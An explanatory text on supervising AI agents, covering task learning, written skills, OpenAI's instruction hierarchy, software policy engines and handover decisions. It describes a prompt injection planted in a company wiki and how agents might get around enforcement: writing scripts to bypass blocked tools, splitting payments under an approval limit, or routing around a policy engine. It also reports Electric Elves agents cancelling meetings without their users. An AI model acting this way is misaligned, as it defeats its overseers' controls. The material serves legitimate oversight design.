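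Independent evaluators tested PLOW with 16 people in August 2006, alongside three other systems that could learn tasks. One learned purely by watching, another had an interface for editing procedures, and the third used a query language that required detailed knowledge of HTML. The procedures people taught PLOW scored an average of 2.82 out of 4 on kinds of questions that the developers had prepared for. The evaluators then gave people one working day to teach any of ten tasks that the developers had never seen, using any of the systems.

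Thirteen of the 16 people used PLOW for at least one task, while the next most popular system had eight users. PLOW accounted for 30 of the 55 procedures they taught that day, and these had the highest average score, 2.2 out of 4. People chose which tasks to teach and which system to use, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the systems. But their choices are good evidence that they preferred to explain a task as they showed it. Teaching was still slow, at just over three tasks per person in a full day. Allen and colleagues attribute this partly to unreliable software and partly to the difficulty of confirming that PLOW had understood.

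### Interactive task learning

A person teaching a colleague moves freely between telling, showing and correcting. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) proposed a research area around agents that could learn in this way. Such an agent learns the definition of a task through natural interaction with a person while trying to perform it. This differs from getting better at a task whose definition is already fixed. A workshop agent may get faster at chasing replies through practice alone, but it can't discover by practice that the organizer counts a speaker as confirmed only once she has a title for the talk.

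Researchers have applied this approach to robots, games, personal assistants and tutoring systems. In some of this work, the agent learns the task and then uses its own planning to perform it, so the teacher doesn't have to specify every step. She can add advice later if the agent chooses badly. Some of these agents have learned various tasks from one example per task. As with Instructo-Soar, though, the teacher can leave out only what the agent already knows or can work out.

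### Skills for language-model agents

A language-model agent can read ordinary English and starts with much of the background knowledge that engineers once had to supply, such as the fact that guests eat lunch. But as *Learning by Doing* (2026) points out, each run starts with the same model and the same prompt, so a successful run doesn't improve the next one. If the agent spends an hour discovering that the college won't hold a room without a purchase order, it may well spend another hour rediscovering this next spring.

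Developers now store such knowledge in *skills*, reusable written procedures that an agent can consult. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions, and sometimes scripts, examples or other files. Unlike an instruction file, which applies to an agent's work in general, a skill covers one kind of task. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) mentions an earlier version of the idea in Voyager, an agent that explored a virtual world and stored working code to reuse later.

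The SkillsBench benchmark measures how much skills help by running each task with and without them, using the same model and harness. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reports its results for 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points but lowered scores on 13 tasks. Skills that the model wrote for itself were no substitute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier figures from the same benchmark. Curated skills raised the score by 16.2 points, while self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 because their advice was incorrect or overly specific. A smaller model with curated skills could outperform a larger one that had none.

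The bottleneck therefore remains, at least on these tasks, because a good procedure still contains something the model doesn't produce for itself. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from handwritten skills. Here are its overall scores, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | No skill | Handwritten skill | Model-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
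| GPT 5.4 Mini | 44.0 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

Here the model-written skills did slightly better than the handwritten ones, but neither helped much. GPT 5.4 Mini did worse with handwritten skills, and its score on infrastructure tasks fell from 60.0 to 43.7. The two benchmarks use different tasks and different skills, which could explain much of the difference in their results. A skill probably helps most when it contains something the model couldn't have guessed, such as the college's rule about purchase orders. If the model already has a good method, a written one may only hinder it.

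A skill can also easily get credit for gains that have another cause. *SkillBuffBench* warns that an agent's memory of earlier runs can contain the same procedure as the skill, so an experiment that doesn't control for memory can't show whether the skill or the memory helped. Many comparisons also run each model in its own company's harness, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

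*Learning by Doing* describes a system from the company Zep in which a strong model solves a task, the system turns the verified record into a skill, and weaker models then attempt the same task with that skill. This is programming by demonstration with a machine as the demonstrator. Verification keeps failed attempts out, but a successful run doesn't show which of its steps mattered. Instructo-Soar had the same problem with the yellow table, and solved it by using rules about what its actions do to simulate each step. A language model can suggest which steps mattered, but without such rules its answer is an informed guess.

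### Checking and correcting what an agent has learned

A supervisor who disagrees with something her agent has learned must find it before she can change it. In a symbolic rule, every condition is visible, and the interpreter applies the rule exactly as written. If a rule for picking things up covers blocks that are too large, a person can see that it doesn't mention size and add the condition. But nobody is going to read 4,700 rules to find one mistake. Soar also stores each step of a method separately, so Instructo-Soar's instructor couldn't tell the agent once to use the gripper method instead of the magnet method and had to repeat her preference at each step.

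A written skill shows the whole method in words the organizer understands. Without knowing anything about the software, she can add an exception such as "unless the college already has our purchase order", a kind that Instructo-Soar couldn't learn. She can also give the same file to a different model. *Skill-Pro* (2026) tests this kind of reuse in text games by learning skills with one small model and giving them to both smaller and larger ones. But while a rule determines what an interpreter will do, a model interprets the sentences in a skill afresh on every run, so she has to test her correction as well as read it.

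Knowing where an instruction came from also helps people decide whether to keep it. In Zep's system, each field of a skill cites the events in the record that support it, and the system can edit one part of a skill without rewriting the rest. If a skill included an instruction to always pay deposits by card, the organizer could trace it to a single booking made on a day when bank transfers weren't working, then delete it with some confidence.

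If the same habit came from training the model itself, there would be no sentence to delete. The organizer could instead write an instruction against the habit, or the developer could train the model further and check that nothing else had changed. McCarthy raised this difficulty in 1959, objecting that a small change in behavior that is easy to describe in words has no simple representation in a "nerve net". But training also gives a model a great deal of knowledge that nobody has managed to write down as rules. A language-model agent can make a reasonable attempt at finding "somewhere with a bit of character", even if no one has labeled the venues.

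## Written instructions and rules enforced by software

An organizer who writes "never pay a deposit above 2,000 euros" in her agent's instruction file makes a larger deposit less likely, but the model may still pay 2,500. If she sets the same limit on the institute's payment card, that payment fails whatever the model chose. The card can't enforce her next instruction, which is to write to the speakers warmly but without gushing.

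A supervisor can constrain a language-model agent with written instructions, which change what the model is likely to do, and with software, which can check each action before it happens and block it. These methods fail in different ways, so it matters which one a supervisor uses for each requirement.

### How instructions reach the model

The harness builds the model's input from a series of messages, each labeled with a role that records its source. OpenAI (2025) lists five roles in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages contain the results of programs the model has called. The application sets the role, and the model can't change it. Text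 from a web page still arrives as a tool message, even if it is presented as coming from OpenAI.

A "system prompt" is the standing text that a developer puts before the conversation. In OpenAI's scheme it would usually be a developer message. The institute's programmers might use it to describe the agent's job and set the budget of 20,000 euros. The organizer's request then follows as a user message.

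Instruction files hold written instructions that an agent's software can add to the prompt automatically. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, which *AGENTS.md Standard* traces to a working group that included Google, OpenAI and Cursor. In Codex, the harness finds these files and adds their contents as a user message before the request, with general files first and those from more specific folders later. It does this for every request, even if the user has forgotten what she wrote in the file.

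A file that the agent opens during its work reaches the model as tool output. The same sentence can therefore have a different standing depending on how it reached the model, because developers want the model to give some message roles more authority than others.

### Whose instruction wins

In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. The table gives the levels as the 2025 version defines them, with examples for an institute that built its workshop agent on an OpenAI model.

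| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Don't help anyone build a weapon |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | Apply stricter rules if the user is a child |
| Developer | The institute's programmers | "Never commit more than 20,000 euros" |
| User | The organizer | "No Sunday travel" |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Don't swear |
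| No authority | Tool output and quoted text | "Book our deluxe package today", on a hotel's website |

The developer and user levels also include some of OpenAI's own defaults, which hold until somebody explicitly overrides them. A guideline can be overridden implicitly, as when a user allows some swearing by asking for a realistic pirate.

To decide what to follow, the model is supposed to work through these steps:

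1. Collect every instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each one the level of the section or message that contains it.
3. Drop any that conflict with the wording or evident intent of a higher one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes.
4. Follow the rest.

Suppose the organizer writes, "Go up to 22,000 if the college needs it." The institute's limit ranks higher, so the agent should stay under 20,000. If she rules out Sundays in one message and accepts them for the speakers from Oslo in the next, the later message applies. But if both instructions about Sundays are in the same file, neither rank nor message order resolves the conflict, and the model has to work out what she probably meant.

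Myers and Morley's supervisor had authority over all the guidance. In the Spec, the organizer ranks below both OpenAI and the institute, and she may never see their messages. If her agent refuses to go above 20,000 euros, she may not know that somebody else set the limit. Ranking instructions by source also takes no account of how much is at stake. A developer's trivial preference outranks something the user cares about deeply, unless the developer's evident purpose leaves room for an exception.

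The 2025 version defaults to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. This carries the same risk as letting prohibitions override requirements, for example when an agent is halfway through moving 40 people from one hotel to another.

Tool output has no authority by default, but a person can give it some. If the organizer tells the agent to follow the booking steps on the college's website, those steps carry her authority. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) describes a further clarification that lets a model treat tool output as authoritative where this matches the user's intent and prevents errors or confusion. Giving a page authority is risky because the user can't know what it will contain when the agent reads it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security updates on a company wiki, where an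 attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that no sensible IT department would ask for this, and check with the user first.

The 2026 version covers in more detail what a model remembers or infers about a person. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If the organizer has ordered vegetarian lunches for her last three workshops but her file specifies a mixed buffet, the agent should order the buffet. The model also shouldn't treat a one-time request made in a particular situation as a lasting preference unless the person describes it as one.

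Mowshowitz notes that the section on controlling side effects has moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. A new passage also prohibits the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work or doing it indirectly. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers because several considerations all favor the same one, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

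OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. Here "can't" describes how OpenAI wants the model to respond when somebody tries. No separate program runs the four steps above or compares the levels, so the same model that reads the instructions also has to apply the ranking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

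Microsoft is drafting a similar document, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft centers on human control and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

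This part of Microsoft's draft covers what the model should give up when it can't meet every requirement, while OpenAI's levels determine whose instruction prevails. Suppose the college wants a deposit of 3,000 euros by Friday, payments above 2,000 need the director's signature, and the director is away. An agent that put finishing the task first could make two payments of 1,500. Under Microsoft's draft, it should instead report that it couldn't book the college. An organizer might be annoyed to lose the room, but splitting the payment would make the director's limit useless. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft when it published it, so there is no evidence yet of how well a model would follow it.

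### How well models follow what they read

Instruction files tend to grow, because adding a line after each mistake is easier than deciding which lines to delete. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) measures how well models follow instructions as the number of instructions grows. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must contain every keyword on a list. Each keyword counts as one instruction, and a program checks which ones appear. Of the 20 models tested, from seven providers, the best included 68% of the keywords on the longest list, which had 500, and so left out about 160. The strongest reasoning models followed nearly all the instructions until the list became long and then declined, while some weaker models declined quickly from the start. Models were also generally more likely to follow instructions near the beginning of the list.

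Those models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones very likely do better. The task also differs from directing an agent. A keyword is either in the report or not, no two keywords conflict, and the model can include them in any order. "Don't pay a deposit before I have seen the contract" is a single instruction, but the model has to apply it at the right moment, perhaps 60 tool calls after reading it.

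An agent that follows each rule reliably can still have a substantial chance of breaking at least one of them. If it follows each of 20 rules 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all 20 in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of runs. Breaking a rule in the other 18% may be acceptable if the rules are only preferences about things like fonts, but not if one of them concerns confidential data.

A model that follows instructions well may still follow the wrong one when instructions from different sources conflict. *IHEval* (2025) tests whether models follow the ranking between sources, using 3,538 examples in nine tasks. The instructions at different levels agree in some examples and conflict in others. All the models tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. That result is now old and is weak evidence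 of how well current models do.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested whether instruction files help programming agents fix problems in real software projects, comparing runs with and without the files. Some tasks came from an established benchmark whose projects had no instruction files, so a language model wrote files for them. Another 138 came from 12 projects whose developers had written their own. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by about 3% on average, while the developers' files raised it by about 4%. Both kinds made the agents take more steps and in many cases raised the cost of a run by over 20%.

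The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and looked through more of the project, but this extra work often didn't help with the problem at hand. The study recommends writing down only what the agent needs. This is consistent with the mixed results for skills.

An average gain of 4% may understate how useful an instruction file is to a supervisor. The study counted a task as successful if the repaired program passed its tests. But an agent can follow instructions to use British spelling in error messages, or to leave another team's folder unchanged, without passing any more tests. The experiment measures how much instruction files improve agents' capability, whereas supervisors mostly write them to have the work done their way.

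### Rules that don't need the agent's cooperation

Researchers building software agents for military and space applications wanted something stronger than a request. Jeffrey Bradshaw, whose criticism of single scales of autonomy came up earlier, worked on a system called KAoS, which enforces policies on agents from outside. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, contrast its policies with the norms that other researchers were giving agents. Developers fixed norms in advance or had agents learn them, each agent decided whether to comply, and penalties followed if it didn't. A KAoS policy differs in all these respects:

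- an administrator can change it while the agents are running;
- it applies without the agents' consent, and they needn't even be aware of it;
- wherever possible, the software prevents a violation instead of punishing it afterwards.

In TRAC, the agent's own interpreter applied the guidance. KAoS instead added the checks to the platform the agents ran on, so that it would work with agents other people had written without KAoS in mind. The administrator therefore didn't have to trust the agent's program, which might be buggy or malicious.

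A KAoS policy permits, forbids or requires a class of actions, or waives such a requirement. It can apply to a single agent, a group of agents, or all agents running in a certain place. A policy for a group also covers agents that join later. Administrators write policies in a graphical tool, which translates them into DAML, a formal language for describing categories and their relations.

In one military experiment, for example, a policy forbids members of a domain called Arabello-HQ to communicate with anyone outside it without encryption. The formal version printed in the paper covers any communication from a member of Arabello-HQ to a destination outside it, with no condition about encryption. Taken literally, it would block all messages to the outside, including encrypted ones. The printed version may be shortened, but it illustrates a risk of enforcement by software. A person or a language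 model reading the English sentence would recognize its purpose, but software enforces the rule as written, including any omissions.

Such checks are convenient to add to language-model agents because a program can inspect each tool call before the harness runs it, without any change to the model. The Arabello-HQ policy depends only on who is sending a message and to whom, but many rules that organizations want to impose on agents also depend on what the agent did earlier.

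### Policies that depend on the agent's earlier steps

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a general form for such rules. An agent's run is a path, a sequence of steps, and each step records its type, what went into it and what came out. Before the agent takes its next step, a program called the policy engine evaluates every policy. Policy *j* is a function

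π*ⱼ*(A, P*ᵢ*, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner;
- P*ᵢ* is the path so far, up to step *i*;
- s\* is the action the agent proposes, whose output nobody knows yet;
- Σ is the state of the organization, including facts that don't appear in this agent's own path, such as which files other agents have opened.

The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must always return the same probability for the same inputs. Otherwise the engine might block an action on Monday and allow the same action on Tuesday, and an auditor couldn't reconstruct why.

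Some policies need only part of this information. To check that an agent has a registered owner, the engine needs only A and can run the check once, before the task starts. If a rule requires a person's approval before any external action, the engine needs the path to check for that approval. To enforce an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders, the engine needs Σ as well, because one agent may learn something from another that it could not have read itself.

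The engine combines the results into a score for the proposed action:

*v* = 1 − Π(1 − π*ⱼ*)

If two policies return 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent. Steering means pausing the run to ask a person or to add a hint to the model's input.

Low scores add up under this formula. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which may be enough to block an action that none of them would have blocked alone. Minor rules could outweigh a vital one in Myers and Morley's scoring for much the same reason. The formula also gives the true probability of a violation only if violations of the different policies are independent. If two policies return 0.5 because both flag the same email address, the combined score rises to 0.75 even though the second result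 adds no new evidence.

Kaptein and colleagues want an organization to choose a risk budget B and get as much useful work from its agents as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within B. The objective has to include usefulness because an engine that blocks everything has no violations. B is meaningful only if the scores are real probabilities, so that seven in ten actions scored at 0.7 are violations. Nobody yet has the labeled records to check this, and in the existing implementation the scores only indicate how serious a concern is.

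That implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. The paper reports no experiments, so it has no figures for how many violations the engine catches or how much legitimate work it blocks. But its argument that some rules need the path doesn't depend on such figures, and a single rule is enough to show why.

### One rule as text, as a list and as a path policy

Suppose a consultancy has the rule "never send client data outside after opening a confidential file" for an agent that can read files and send email. The agent is arranging for an outside printer to produce a report for a client.

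As a written instruction, the rule goes into the system prompt unchanged. The model will probably understand it, including parts that would be hard to define, such as what counts as client data. But while answering the printer's question, it has to connect the rule with a file it opened 50 steps earlier. It may also read an email in which someone posing as the client asks for the contract "as agreed". The instruction makes a leak less likely, but if the model still proposes a message that leaks client data, nothing stops it from being sent.

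An access list states which kinds of action an agent may take. In Kaptein and colleagues' notation, where τ\* is the type of the proposed action, the list is a very simple policy:

π(A, P*ᵢ*, s\*, Σ) = 0 if τ\* is on the list of actions allowed to A, and 1 otherwise.

When software enforces permissions, an agent without permission to send email can't send any through its tools, however it interprets its instructions.

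| Step | Action | What the rule requires | List with email | List without email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the printer's price list | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| 2 | Emails the client's delivery address to the printer | Allow | Allows | Blocks |
| 3 | Opens the client's confidential contract | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| 4 | Emails a question to a colleague in the firm | Allow | Allows | Blocks |
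| 5 | Emails the delivery address to the printer again | Block | Allows | Blocks |

Neither list matches the rule, and a more detailed list wouldn't either. Steps 2 and 5 can be identical, with the same sender, recipient and text, but the rule allows one and blocks the other. A function that depends only on the agent and the proposed action must treat both steps the same way, so it can't enforce the rule. Neither can a filter that reads every outgoing email. Only step 3, which is in the path, distinguishes the two cases.

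The firm could take away the agent's email permission after step 3. That would more or less work, but the list would no longer be static. A program would have to watch for confidential files and change the list when the agent opens one, and such a program is a path policy.

As a path policy, the rule is

π(A, P*ᵢ*, s\*, Σ) = 1 if s\* sends client data to an outside address and some step in P*ᵢ* opened a confidential file, and 0 otherwise.

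The engine can set a flag when the agent opens a confidential file and check that flag whenever the agent proposes to send something, without rereading the whole path. Most practical policies need only a few such values, so checking them takes little time compared with running the language model.

The result depends on the labels. If nobody has marked the contract as confidential, the flag never changes and step 5 goes through, which is the same weakness as a missing label in TRAC. Client data is also much harder to recognize than an outside address. A program can search for a client's phone number, but it will probably miss "the Hamburg people are short of cash until spring". Kaptein and colleagues' example of such a policy avoids this problem by scoring every outgoing message on the most sensitive data the agent has touched, regardless of what the message contains. If the scale runs to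 4 and the contract is a 3, every later email to an outsider scores 0.75, even if it contains only "See you on Tuesday". A rule enforced by software therefore tends to be either stricter than the written instruction or easier to get around.

Enforcement is harder with a second agent. The first agent might open the contract and save a summary, and the second might read the summary and write to the printer. The second agent's path contains no confidential file, so to catch this, Σ has to record that the summary came from the contract. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of one agent's history should follow its output into another agent's record.

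### Ways around the check

Enforcement also depends on every action passing through the engine. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the engine but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without it. By their account, agents using Kyvvu's engine call it before each step. This counts as enforced if the harness makes the call automatically, because the model can't skip it. If the model has to make the call itself, the engine is only as reliable as a written instruction to use it.

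An agent that can write and run programs poses the most obvious problem. If its email tool blocks a message, it could write a short script that contacts the mail server directly, and the engine would detect only one step, "run script". The remedy is to run such scripts in a closed environment whose only route to the outside is through tools that the engine checks. The Model Spec has a passage about not getting around restrictions indirectly, but that again relies on the model to follow it.

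The engine may also crash, and the firm must then either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. Where regulation requires guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping them. The engine's logs also need protection, because a full record of what the agents read contains the data that the policies are meant to keep from leaking.

They also assume that agents don't study the engine and plan around it. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile. An agent that remembered its scores from earlier runs could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless. It wouldn't need a hostile aim, because an agent that is good at finishing tasks will look for another route when the engine blocks one.

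### What a program can't judge

At step 5, the policy blocks sending the printer a delivery address it has had since step 2. A sensible colleague would allow it, because resending the address reveals nothing new. The firm could add an exception for data the recipient already has, but the next odd case would need another exception. The software applies the policy as written, even when its author would have wanted a different result.

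Other wishes can't become policies of this kind. A program can check that an invitation goes to 40 addresses and contains the right date, but not whether it is warm without gushing. It can require a report every evening, as KAoS's obligations allow, and detect when none arrives, but an agent could meet that requirement by sending only "Work continues" each night. Software can also prevent a bad booking by refusing the payment, but it can't ensure that the agent makes a good one.

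A developer could ask a second language model to judge the email's tone. That may work well, but the check is then also probabilistic, and an outsider's text might sway the second model just as it swayed the first. Kaptein and colleagues don't accept such a model as a policy, because it may give different answers to the same input. They treat its verdict as another step in the path, which a deterministic policy can require before the email is sent.

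It makes sense to put important rules in both the prompt and the engine. If only the engine has the rule about client data, the agent may open the contract at step 3 for a minor detail and then be blocked from emailing the printer at step 5. If the rule is also in the prompt, the agent can send its emails before opening the contract. The engine then has less to block, but it still enforces the rule when the model fails to apply it.

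The organizer could sort her wishes by how much harm a breach would do and whether a program could detect it. The limit on deposits belongs on the payment card. A program could check travel dates for Sundays, but a mistake would mean an apology and a changed ticket, so a line in the instruction file will probably do. Her wishes about the tone of the invitations can only be written instructions.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy for a while in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, before enforcing it. The consultancy would then learn how often its agents email outsiders after opening a confidential file, and how many of those emails are harmless, such as a note confirming a meeting.

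## When an agent should act, ask or hand over a decision

A supervisor can use a consultation requirement to reserve certain choices for herself, and a policy engine can pause an agent until somebody approves its next action. Both work only for cases that somebody anticipated. If the college tells the workshop agent that the following week is also possible, probably no rule applies, and the agent has to work out whether to change the dates, ask the organizer or leave things as they are.

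Every question interrupts the organizer, and the work may stall if she doesn't see it, so asking may be less cautious than it seems. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analyzed the choice in terms of probabilities and drawbacks. Software assistants of the time often guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at the wrong moment, and gave people few ways to correct the result. Horvitz wanted a mixed-initiative design, in which automation works together with the user's ordinary clicking and typing.

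### A threshold for acting

Suppose a user opens an email, and her assistant estimates from the text the probability *p* that she wants to put a meeting in her calendar. The assistant can open the calendar or do nothing, and she either wants the calendar or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The method works with any such numbers, for example these:

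| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens it | 1 | 0.1 |
| The assistant does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the assistant fails to open the calendar when the user wants it, she can still open it herself, so that outcome has a value of 0.4. An unwanted calendar that suddenly covers the email she is reading has a value of only 0.1.

The assistant doesn't know which column applies, so it weights each utility by its probability:

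expected utility of acting = 1 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.9*p*

expected utility of doing nothing = 0.4 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

These are equal when *p* = 0.6. Above this threshold the assistant should open the calendar, and below it the assistant should do nothing. In general, if *L* is what the user loses when the assistant acts against her wishes (here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9) and *B* is what she gains when it acts in line with them (1 − 0.4 = 0.6), the threshold is

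*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6

The threshold changes with the circumstances. If the user is in a hurry, failing to show a calendar she wants is worse. Lowering the utility of that outcome from 0.4 to 0.1 raises *B* to 0.9 and reduces the threshold to 0.5. If she is concentrating on something else, showing an unwanted calendar is worse, so *L* and the threshold both rise.

The assistant can also ask. A question is usually better than an unwanted action, but not as good as simply doing what the user wanted. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the calendar, and *p* is the probability that she does. Doing nothing is better than asking when 1 − 0.6*p* > 0.8, which means *p* is below about 0.33. Acting is better than asking when 0.1 + 0.9*p* > 0.8, which means *p* is above about 0.78. The assistant should ask only when *p* is between these two values.

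Asking helps most at *p* = 0.6, where acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.64. If an assistant's questions are so annoying that asking is worth less than 0.64, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should follow its best guess.

### LookOut

Horvitz tried this in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. The developers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut compared the estimate with its two thresholds to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

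Much of LookOut's design limits the disruption caused by wrong guesses. If a message mentioned no particular time, LookOut opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of inventing an appointment. It also waited before offering help, because users wanted to read the message first. Horvitz found that reading time increased with message length, but not linearly.

LookOut could also ask its questions through a talking animated character. If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if she probably wanted help, or if she said "hmmm". Horvitz had in mind a "courteous butler" who occasionally makes suggestions and notices when people are too busy to reply.

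Horvitz reports no figures on how often LookOut guessed correctly or how much time it saved, so LookOut illustrates his analysis but doesn't really test it. LookOut's task was also easy in one respect, because a user who ignored its question was no worse off than if it had never asked, and nobody else was waiting for her answer.

### How the Electric Elves failed

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, the system of office assistants whose learned rules turned out too broad. The three researchers' group at the University of Southern California used it in 2000. Everyone in the group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday often had to decide whether to tell the others that its user would be late. The user knew best whether she would be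 late, but her colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for her answer.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's earlier choices. It learned one set of rules for what she would decide and another for whether she wanted to make the decision herself. When the rules told it to ask, it asked and then waited indefinitely, and colleagues who had come to the meeting wasted their time. The developers added a time limit, after which Friday would make the decision if it had received no answer in five minutes. This helped in tests, but when the group began using the system around the clock, it failed badly:

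- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
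- Tambe's Friday volunteered its user for a presentation that Tambe was unwilling to give. This also happened after a time limit ran out.

The time limit stopped Friday from waiting forever, but it returned the decision to Friday even when Friday was likely to get it wrong. That may not matter much for a small delay, but for a meeting with the director, Friday should have looked for a way to give its user more time.

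### Planning several handovers

Scerri and colleagues proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. Some steps pass the decision to a person or an agent, and others change the arrangements with other people, usually to buy time. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has the decision makes it. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. HDA adds a delay, D, before the agent takes over.

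To compare strategies, the agent needs four ingredients:

- *decision quality*: how good a decision the person or the agent is likely to make, taking into account the harm of a mistake;
- *chance of reply*: how likely the person is to answer by a given time;
- *cost of waiting*: what the delay costs everyone else, up to a deadline after which it can do no more harm;
- *actions that buy time*: how much time each one gains and what it costs.

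Let *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ be the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, *f*(*t*) the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) the cost of waiting until then. If the agent asks and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) d*t*] × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

The first part covers the cases in which she replies in time, and the second covers the rest.

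Suppose the workshop organizer hasn't appeared at a planning meeting, and her agent must tell the others whether to start without her. Her decision would be worth 10 and the agent's 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5, for at most 20 minutes. There is a 70% chance that she replies, with an exponentially distributed response time averaging five minutes. There is a 30% chance that her phone is off and she never replies.

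If the agent decides at once, the result is worth 4.0. If it asks and waits indefinitely, the replies contribute 0.7 × (10 − 2.45) ≈ 5.3, because waiting for a reply reduces the value by about 2.45 on average. In the other 30% of cases nobody ever decides and the others lose the full 10, which subtracts 0.3 × 10 = 3. The total is about 2.3, so asking and waiting indefinitely is worse than deciding at once.

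The agent does better than with either option if it asks, waits up to five minutes for a reply, and then decides itself if none comes. She replies in time in 44% of cases, contributing 3.96 after subtracting the loss from waiting. In the other 56%, the agent's decision is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which contributes 0.84 and brings the total to 4.8.

Five minutes is close to the best limit. At the start, a reply arrives at a rate of 0.14 a minute and would improve the decision by 6, so waiting gains 0.84 a minute and loses 0.5. The longer she is silent, the more likely it is that her phone is off. After about six minutes the gain has fallen to 0.5 a minute, and the agent should stop waiting. If she were certain to reply eventually, with the same average delay, the gain would stay at 1.2 a minute and the agent should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an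 agent should eventually take control back only if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions.

The agent could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, so that the others can return to their desks. If it does this at time Δ, gains *d* minutes and incurs a cost *c*, the total cost by a later time *t* is

*W*(Δ) + [*W*(*t* − *d*) − *W*(Δ − *d*)] + *c*

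Waiting carries no penalty before a meeting is due to start. If the agent postpones the meeting after five minutes, it has already lost 2.5, but it can then wait until minute 15 with no further loss beyond the penalty for postponing. With that penalty set at 1, the strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 2.3 |
| Decide at once | 4.0 |
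| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 4.8 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, decide after 15 | 5.6 |
| Postpone at once, ask, decide after 15 minutes | 7.0 |

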